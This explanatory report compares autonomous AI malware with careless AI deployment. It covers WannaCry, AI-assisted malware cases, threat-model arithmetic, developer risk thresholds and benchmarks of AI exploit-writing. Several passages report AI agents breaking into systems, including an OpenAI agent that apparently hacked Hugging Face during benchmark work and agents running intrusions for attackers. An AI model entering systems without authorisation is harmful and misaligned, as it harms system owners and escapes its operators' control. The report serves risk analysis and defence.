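# Autonomous AI Malware and Careless AI Deployment: Threat Models, Evidence and Differences

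## What are autonomous AI malware and careless deployment?

Autonomous AI malware is malicious software, or a larger attack system, in which an AI model chooses the steps of a break-in without a person directing each one. Careless deployment means putting an AI system to use without reasonable precautions, but without intending the harm that follows. Autonomous malware is a matter of crime and espionage, while careless deployment is closer to an industrial accident, but in 2026 both led to AI systems entering computers without the owners' permission. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack run entirely by AI. A few months earlier, an agent belonging to OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently without aiming at specific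 targets.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. The history of one flaw in Microsoft Windows illustrates most of the other terms.

The US National Security Agency knew of this flaw for more than five years and had an exploit for it, EternalBlue. It did not tell Microsoft because it wanted to use the exploit in its own operations. During those years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, and on 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, an update that removes the flaw. From that day the flaw was an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability with a fix, but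 many users had not installed the patch. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to use.

On 12 May somebody used it in WannaCry, which was both ransomware and a worm. Ransomware locks files so that attackers can demand payment for them, and a worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, on the damage to the National Health Service (NHS), says WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, for instance because they had shut down their own email as a precaution. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled, although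 the attack did not specifically target the health service. A security researcher stopped the locking that evening by activating a kill switch in the program.

Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier. The time between a fix's release and its installation on a machine is called the patch window. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but they did not yet have the fix. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, but it could not force hospitals to act. None of the 88 trusts it had inspected before the attack had passed. By late 2018, millions of computers around the world still had the flaw.

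Zero-days get more attention than n-days, and they are becoming more common in attacks. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, as Otto reported. But John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. When attackers can build a working exploit sooner, unpatched systems are at greater risk, even if nobody finds a new flaw.

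### Agents

WannaCry spread without a human operator, so a worm is already autonomous in one sense. But it followed fixed instructions, so it could not devise another way into a machine patched against its exploit.

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and left to work through many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. On its own, the model only replies to a person, who decides what to do with the reply. In an agent, a second program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, the program performs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. If a command fails, the model reads the error message and can try something different. Agents are mostly used for ordinary office and programming work.

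According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), agentic AI changes ransomware mainly by making attacks faster and leaving more of the decisions to the system. Human attackers need days or weeks to explore a network, get in, move between machines and copy out the data. An agentic system can do all of this within minutes or hours, and it reorders its actions when one fails. The survey treats this as more automation rather than a new class of exploit, which fits Hultquist's remark about known flaws.

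### Three degrees of AI involvement

People apply the phrase "AI malware" to at least three arrangements, and they leave very different amounts for a human to decide.

The mildest form is malware that a person wrote with AI help but that contains no AI itself. FunkSec, a strain of ransomware, is a likely example, because several researchers have judged that a language model wrote part of it. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, found seven versions that FunkSec's makers had compiled within six days in January 2025, a pace that suggests AI assistance. According to Unit 42, the AI changes how the code is written but not how it runs, so FunkSec behaves like other ransomware on a victim's computer.

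A second kind of malware queries a language model while it runs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program gets commands from a language model on an outside service and runs them to collect documents and details of the computer. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model's role was small, however, because PROMPTSTEAL's developers had already decided what to steal and the model only supplied the commands.

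Malware of this kind also depends on access to a model that someone else runs. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code and could not yet compromise a victim's device. Malware that included its own model would not have this weakness, but *AI Malware*, an analysis of cases up to late 2025 by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found no confirmed example.

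In other systems, the model chooses the steps and sometimes the targets. This report calls only these systems autonomous AI malware, though people still have some role in them. In September 2025 a group labelled GTG-1002, probably linked to China, used agents running on Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to attack about 30 organisations. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks, records that the agents looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them and sorted the data they found with minimal human involvement. A person still reviewed and approved a summary of the data before any of it left the victim's network.

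The system behind the attack that Google reported in November 2026, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent, needed less supervision. It follows patches for widely used software, infers which flaw each one repairs, drafts an exploit and runs it against machines that have not yet installed the update. Otto reported that the victim data on its server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, so a person may well have chosen the targets, even if nobody directed the steps. Matthews noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system successfully attacked.

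### Why press reports confuse them

Recorded Future defines AI malware broadly, as any malicious software whose core development or behaviour while running depends on generative AI. This covers both FunkSec and exploit_agent. To distinguish such cases, it proposes a five-level scale and reserves the highest level for campaigns that agents manage from end to end with no human oversight. It placed nearly every case up to late 2025 on the lowest three levels and none on the fifth. GTG-1002 was the only case on the fourth, and critics objected that people had still stepped in at some decision points, for about 10% of the work.

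Security companies also benefit from being first. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements between July and November 2025, and one of them concerned a project from New York University. ESET (2025), a security firm, announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware after finding samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built the program to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. The confusion began when the team uploaded its prototype, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET added a correction on 3 September 2025 that called PromptLock a proof of concept, but the company still described it as the first. Its post also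 acknowledged that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack.

Other claims have no basis at all. Expel's *AI malware* describes a research paper that linked WannaCry to generative AI, although the worm spread in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The publishers eventually withdrew the paper, but executives had already used it to justify security spending.

Counts of malware samples can overstate or understate the threat from AI malware. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' machines. The rest were mostly research code, tests of security products, and ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. This is good evidence against the more sensational headlines of 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026, because the customer data end in June 2025, before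 GTG-1002 and exploit_agent. Researchers also found exploit_agent on an exposed server, not on a victim's computer, and a collection of malicious files from victims could easily miss a system whose AI runs only on the attacker's side.

A single campaign can also mix degrees of autonomy. In a separate report, Unit 42 described an "autonomous hacking campaign" by a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent looked for targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the intrusions with confirmed impact came from manual work. An accurate statement about autonomous attacks can also go out of date quickly. Before the November announcement, Google said it had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

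### Careless deployment and the three kinds of fault

Of the actual break-ins described so far, only the one at Hugging Face seems to have come from an AI system whose operator, the person or organisation running it, intended no harm. For example, a company might give an agent the passwords to its customer database and let it work overnight unsupervised. A laboratory might test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems, and overlook an internet connection.

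"Careless" covers two kinds of fault, recklessness and negligence, and both differ from intent. In each of the following invented cases, an agent breaks into the same hospital and copies the same patient records.

| Fault | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants the break-in to happen. | A thief instructs the agent to get into the hospital and take the records. |
| Recklessness | Someone is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead. | An engineer saw the agent get out of its sandbox yesterday. She runs it again without a repair because a deadline is close. |
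| Negligence | Someone fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not they noticed the risk. | An engineer never checks whether the sandbox connects to the internet. It does. |

The two engineers may have used identical equipment. They differ in what each knew beforehand, which an outsider may learn only from emails, test logs or testimony. Courts apply more exact legal tests, which vary by country and offence.

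All three words describe people and organisations, not the model. An agent can spend hours trying to break into a system because its task seems to require it, even though nobody responsible for the agent wants or expects this. exploit_agent didn't need a person at each step, but the intent still belongs to whoever built it and put it to work on other people's computers.

One incident can also involve more than one kind of fault. Whoever released WannaCry meant to extort money. The hospitals whose computers it locked intended no harm, but they had not fixed a known flaw despite repeated warnings. NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that relatively simple action would have protected them.

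In every row of the table, the hospital is in much the same position the morning after the break-in. An unfamiliar program is in its network, its records are gone, and the staff do not yet know whether a thief or a laboratory is responsible. Such a break-in can come from an attacker or from an operator who meant no harm. How do the two cases differ, and to whom does the difference matter: the victim, the operator, the company that developed the model, or the court that has to assign blame?

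## Who would use AI to exploit software, and what would they gain?

An attacker, unlike a careless operator, has a reason to break in. Security specialists describe such reasons in a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, how, and what they would get out of it. For attacks that use AI to exploit software, the threat model is a chain with five links:

1. an actor with a motive
2. access to a capable AI model
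3. a pool of vulnerable targets
4. defences that fail to stop the attack
5. a way to turn the break-in into profit or damage

WannaCry had every link in the chain except the second, because its attackers used a stolen government exploit where an attacker today might use an AI model. Attackers need the whole chain, since a criminal who copies a company's files earns nothing without a way to sell them or frighten the company into paying. An accidental break-in needs fewer links, because it can happen without a motive or a buyer.

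Attackers have several ways to get access to a model. They can open an account with an AI company and try to get round its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to limit misuse. They can run an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone use it outside the developer's control. They can also steal access, which leaves them little reason to worry about what a model costs to run. Matthews reported that Google had found some criminals reselling stolen access to paid AI services and others breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total.

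### Putting numbers on the chain

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turned a similar chain into arithmetic. They estimated the money that victims could expect to lose each year to a given type of attack:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

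Because the factors multiply, moderate changes compound. If AI raised each of the four by half, losses would grow about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The model assumes that an attacker must complete every necessary step, so it multiplies the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The team took the steps from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which groups them under 14 objectives such as getting in, moving between machines and copying data out. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each 80% likely to work once the one before it has worked. The whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

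The researchers built nine scenarios, from phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) to state espionage. For each, they first used incident data and expert review to estimate losses in a world where AI gave attackers no real help. Then they asked how the factors behind those losses would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 security experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts. A simulation then combined the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range of possible losses.

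In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task on the two benchmarks. But in the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the human experts are right, the other eight results may be serious underestimates. No data yet connect benchmark scores to actual losses, so it is hard to say which group is right.

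The model assumes that safeguards never stop attackers from using the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not react, which raises the estimates. Other limitations probably lower them. The method multiplies existing rates of attack, so it cannot account for a kind of attack that has never happened. It also counts only economic damage, and experts find the damage from rare catastrophes hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the large gap between their two groups of estimators supports that advice. Their comparisons between types of attacker seem more useful, though these also rest mostly on guesses generated by a language model.

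### What each kind of attacker gains

People with little training mainly gain the ability to carry out attacks that would otherwise require more skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), noted that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, phishing by amateurs had the largest increase in expected losses at 2025 levels of AI. The simulated experts reasoned that models could already research a victim and write an email tailored to them.

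Phishing, however, exploits people rather than flaws in software. There is less evidence that novices can exploit software with AI, although Google has warned that autonomous hacking systems could let criminals with limited technical expertise carry out such attacks. A novice who gets into a company's network still has to negotiate a ransom and collect it without alerting the police.

Organised criminals already know how to break in, or can pay somebody who does. AI mostly saves them time, which lets them attack more victims. Murray and colleagues compared ransomware attacks on small and large companies to see whether AI would let the same gangs move up to richer, better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of it. In their model, gangs attacking small companies grew in number and had more successes, while attacks on large companies increased only modestly. One plausible explanation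 is that many small companies were not worth a skilled criminal's time, but may be worth attacking when an AI agent can do the work quickly.

States don't need to make money from a break-in, since their goal may be to steal documents or disable a power plant. They already have trained staff, patience and often their own stock of zero-days, so AI adds less to their skill than to the number of operations the same staff can run at once.

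Murray and colleagues' model even estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce expected losses from top-level state espionage, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder very good operators. This result deserves little weight, partly because the researchers traced some of it to the language model, which gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so lost some of the extreme cases. Also, GTG-1002, the group probably linked to China, had already used agents by then, which suggests that at least one capable group found the tools useful despite their flaws.

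For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts expected little from the AI of 2025 because it could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. They saw this as a single, narrow obstacle and expected much more from a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

### Helping an attacker and replacing one

Most of these gains come from giving a human attacker a better tool. When an agent runs the whole attack, the attacker's working hours no longer limit the number of attempts.

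According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI was not ready to carry out cyberattacks alone. It could help at several stages, for instance by identifying targets and writing malicious code, but it could not reliably complete long sequences of steps without humans. Agents in research settings issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

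A month earlier, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) had argued nearly the opposite. It said that in less than a year, the threat had moved from AI that assists individuals to autonomous agents that conduct complex attacks faster than any human team could.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an unreliable attack can still work. Suppose an agent gets into only 5% of the networks it tries, and the attempts are independent. Against 100 networks, it has a 99.4% chance of at least one success and can expect five. That success rate would disappoint a company that hired a human for a single important job, but it is good enough for a criminal who does not mind which company pays. Reliability matters more to a state that wants one particular ministry's files.

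The February judgement is also out of date. By November, Google had found exploit_agent, and OpenAI had released a model it considers capable of new attacks on well-protected systems.

### How developers set thresholds

AI companies use threat models to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. They set a threshold, which is a level of ability, and commit to certain measures if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most cybercrime causes far less harm. The framework's two cybersecurity thresholds both use the word "hardened", which describes a system strengthened against attack.

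| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm that OpenAI fears | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either entire operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Many more attacks of the kinds that already exist | Have strong safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
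| Critical | Find zero-days of every degree of severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal | A catastrophe caused by one actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

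A model needs only one of the two abilities in a row to reach that level. The High level concerns the volume of familiar attacks, while the Critical level concerns attacks that defenders have no experience with. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and rare.

OpenAI's models passed both thresholds within a year. In December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

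OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on an exploit-writing benchmark, but this was weaker evidence of its ability because OpenAI suspected the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during it Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out. In expert-led tests, the model also found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working exploits. The browser exploit let it run commands on the underlying computer.

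This is strong evidence that the model is skilled at finding zero-days. Extending that to "many" critical systems is a judgement, because the results OpenAI described in detail mostly concern browsers, their components and operating systems. The judgement is reasonable, since many other systems depend on such software. Still, OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that an outside company, Irregular, took part in the testing.

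The requirement to halt development was hard to apply because the 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI had to work this out while preparing the release. It paused activities that did not meet its new security controls and delayed parts of Astra's development, then concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

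OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious people using the model to attack others and the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. The same ability leads to a Critical rating in both cases, so a model that would be valuable to a thief is also riskier when a careless tester uses it.

Other developers set different thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is for cyberattacks, so a model's hacking ability does not by itself cross any threshold in the policy. This does not mean that Anthropic ignores hacking, because it limits the policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its rules for users and other work.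 The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does have a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

Murray and colleagues object to thresholds of ability in general, because a company that measures only what a model can do cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. They would rather set limits on expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also argues for calculating risk, using networks of linked probabilities that analysts can revise as evidence comes in. The objection is sound, but the disagreement among Murray and colleagues' own estimators shows that nobody is close to an estimate reliable enough to use in deciding whether to release a model. For now, laboratories can at least test whether a model has reached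 a threshold of ability.

### A race to patch

The most immediate change for defenders is how much time they have to patch. Suppose a company patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every *h* days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 2^(−t/h). The table gives illustrative values of this share when a working exploit arrives 20 days or one day after the patch.

| Days to patch half the remaining machines (*h*) | Still exposed on day 20 | Still exposed on day 1 |
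|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 98% |
| 7 | 14% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.01% | 63% |

The company in the first row patches slowly and was already badly exposed, so a faster exploit finds about 1.6 times as many unpatched machines. The more careful company in the second row loses more of its advantage, because the faster exploit finds 6.6 times as many. To be no worse off than before, the slow company would have to patch 20 times as fast, halving its number of unpatched machines every day and a half. Many organisations would struggle to do that, because they test patches before installing them and cannot restart a hospital's or a factory's computers whenever they like.

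The formula underestimates how many machines remain unpatched in the long run. With *h* = 30, only about one machine in a million should remain unpatched after 600 days. But millions of computers still had the flaw behind WannaCry roughly that long after Microsoft fixed it. Some owners patch late and others never do, so the share of unpatched machines levels off long before it reaches zero.

### Was finding flaws ever the hard part?

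A sceptic could point to those forgotten machines and argue that AI's ability to discover zero-days should make little difference to ordinary crime. If millions of computers have known flaws, criminals do not need AI to find new ones. Hultquist's remark about known, unfixed flaws supports the premise, and so does WannaCry.

The premise is largely right, but it doesn't explain what did hold attackers back. Skilled people had to spend time building the exploit, finding exposed machines, getting through each network and deciding what was worth taking. Agents can now do some of this work. The advantage of a system like exploit_agent is that it can reach unpatched machines sooner and move on to the next one without a person. Hultquist described these gains in speed and scale, and OpenAI's High threshold, which emphasizes bottlenecks, covers them even when no zero-day is involved.

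However, a gang that makes a thousand times as many attempts should not expect a thousand times the income. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios. The simulated experts' rationale was that more attempts attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. Google also found that autonomous tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise, and that some AI-written exploits fail.

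The sceptical argument is weakest for well-defended targets. An organisation that patches within days leaves few known flaws open, so an attacker set on breaching it may need a zero-day. States often have such targets. An attacker with a High model may be nearly as dangerous to a small business with old software as one with a Critical model, but the difference could be large for a well-run power company or ministry.

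Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may favour defenders before the most dangerous abilities become widely available. But a patch protects only the machines that install it, and a system like exploit_agent can use the patch to locate the flaw. If AI leads software makers to release many more patches, attackers will have many more known flaws to try on anyone who is slow to install the patches.

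## Can AI find flaws in software and write working exploits?

A patch can reveal where a flaw is, but an attacker still needs an exploit for it. Reports about AI and hacking often run three different tasks together:

- finding a flaw, by noticing a mistake in the code that might affect security
- triggering it, by producing an input that makes the mistake happen
- exploiting it, by turning the mistake into dependable control over the software

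Suppose a photo viewer mishandles certain damaged pictures. Someone who suspects the mistake from reading the code has found a flaw, and a picture that crashes the viewer proves the flaw is real. An exploit is a picture that runs the attacker's commands whenever anyone opens it. A crash is enough for a developer who wants to repair the viewer, but a thief needs an exploit, and many crashes never lead to one.

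By late 2026, the best AI models could find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. They still failed on many flaws, most often against well-defended targets.

### From Mayhem to GPT-4

Researchers were automating this work long before ChatGPT. DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, announced that a machine called Mayhem had won its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament without human players. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven machines reached the final. According to DARPA, the machines spent nearly twelve hours looking for flaws and protecting computers on an isolated network. Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. It finished last, although it was ahead of some of them at times.

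Earlier exploit-writing programs often relied on strong assumptions, such as the flaw being of a certain kind or some defences being off (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). A language model has no such built-in restriction, because it can read any code and any description of a flaw.

Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in real software, including websites and Python packages. The agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be luck. GPT-4 could usually exploit a flaw that had been described to it but could hardly ever find one itself. Later scores therefore depend heavily on how much the testers tell the agent at the start.

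### Triggering a known flaw

*CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a description of a real flaw and the unpatched code, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In the first round of tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks with its reasoning mode on and 7.7% with it off. By June 2026, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to selected security partners, had reached 85.6%, according to CyberMaterial.

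The agents in the original study sometimes triggered a different flaw from the one in the description. The researchers followed up by having agents search 431 open-source projects for any flaw, and the agents found 25 more zero-days. So even the models of 2025 could find new flaws, about one for every 17 projects.

A model can score high on CyberGym without being able to break into anything. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that benchmarks that count a crash as success leave out the hardest part of exploitation. Brumley co-wrote papers on an older approach, automatic exploit generation, in 2011 and 2012. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, test the part that CyberGym leaves out.

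### Why 210 flags made only 120 successes

In ExploitGym, an agent starts with an input that already triggers a software flaw and has to turn that input into an exploit. Wang and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, built 898 tasks from real flaws. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 193 from the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

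The agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret it can read only by running unauthorised code. For the main results, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The researchers switched off the software's standard defences and ran the models without the filters that apply to ordinary users.

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because the other 90 were captured through a different flaw from the one assigned. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally it rejected the assigned flaw as unusable and looked for another. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected partners, captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted.

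Wang and colleagues had good reasons for not counting the rest. They wanted to compare models on the same flaws, and a defender may need to know how serious a particular flaw is. Old versions of software also contain flaws that have since become public, so an agent may remember an easier way in. An attacker, however, would not care which flaw worked. The better measure is arguably 210 for the danger to an outdated computer and 120 for skill with an assigned flaw.

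AI judges decide whether an exploit used the right flaw. The researchers compared two of them with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times, and in the other two cases it accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

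Standard defences prevented most of these successes. Wang and colleagues turned them back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview again solved 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 120, and the older GPT-5.4 solved 3 of 54. The four weakest models solved none. The models that had solved more tasks generally lost a smaller share of them to the defences.

Scores on ExploitGym rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4% for the new model, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In May, all seven models together had solved 239 tasks, or 27%, even with some runs of six hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI set no time limit and used a revised version with 869 tasks. The revised version also keeps agents offline, which is sensible because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym.

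### A perfect score, and a lower one on recent flaws

ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, all in V8, but it records how far an agent gets with each. Lee and Brumley defined 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the agent's choice. V8's usual defences stay on, which makes the test harder than ExploitGym's main one, but the agent receives the patch, so it does not have to find the flaw. The table gives the number of the 41 flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

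| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | $0.81 |

None of the eight models then on public sale completed an exploit under these conditions, although GPT-5.5 completed one when it ran inside OpenAI's own programming tool. Most of the eight could trigger a good share of the flaws. A benchmark that tested only whether models could cause a crash would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview. It would not have shown the gap in their ability to complete exploits, which matters most to an attacker.

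Mythos Preview made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, at $204 per attempt. This came to about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw. In May, using the AI therefore already cost less per exploited flaw than the reward, even with failed attempts included.

Less than four months later, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. In OpenAI's version of the score, a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Otherwise it gets a fraction for the steps it completed, so Sol may have fully exploited fewer than 78.5% of the flaws.

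In one task that OpenAI gives as an example of the memorisation it suspected, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. ExploitGym would not have counted this as a success, but ExploitBench's automatic grader checks that the code ran, regardless of which flaw made it possible.

OpenAI's rebuilt test uses 20 V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, which reached 11.5% at similar settings when Sol ran into fewer limits.

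Memory is not the only possible explanation for the drop from 100% to 39.0%. The rebuilt test measures only whether the model ran its own code, which some of the 20 flaws may not allow. The two scores also seem to treat repeated attempts differently. The old one counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeds, while the new one is presumably an average over many attempts, since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92). Real flaws differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than that, but the scoring rule can still make a large difference.

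Comparing the two models on the rebuilt test is more useful than looking at either model's drop. Astra did at least three times as well as Sol. Neither could have memorised the flaws in that test unless Sol's training data were newer than Astra's, which is very unlikely because Sol is the older model.

### FrontierCyber: no planted flaw and no hint

Both benchmarks specify which flaw the agent should use. In FrontierCyber, a private test by the security company Irregular, the agent gets current software or hardware and a goal, such as reading data it should not have access to. The target has no planted flaws, and the agent must work out its own method. Depending on the challenge, it may have to find a zero-day or use a known flaw in a realistic setup.

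Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had predicted the difficulty of each challenge.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Apart from Elite, the difficulty labels did not predict the models' results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Models and human experts may find different challenges difficult.

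Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. With so few challenges, this is weak evidence of a fixed limit. A model able to solve a third of all such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. However, the result is consistent with Irregular's broader finding that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

In OpenAI's tests, however, Astra wrote working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, although the supervising experts gave it no ideas and did not steer its research. It had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked it to try again on the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The exploit for the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

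The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's result shows that success is possible with a lot of time and computing power. But a browser maker can't use it to estimate how often such an attempt would work, because it covers two targets that OpenAI chose and has not named. Irregular's lower success rates are a better guide for that estimate.

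### Doubts that new flaws cannot settle

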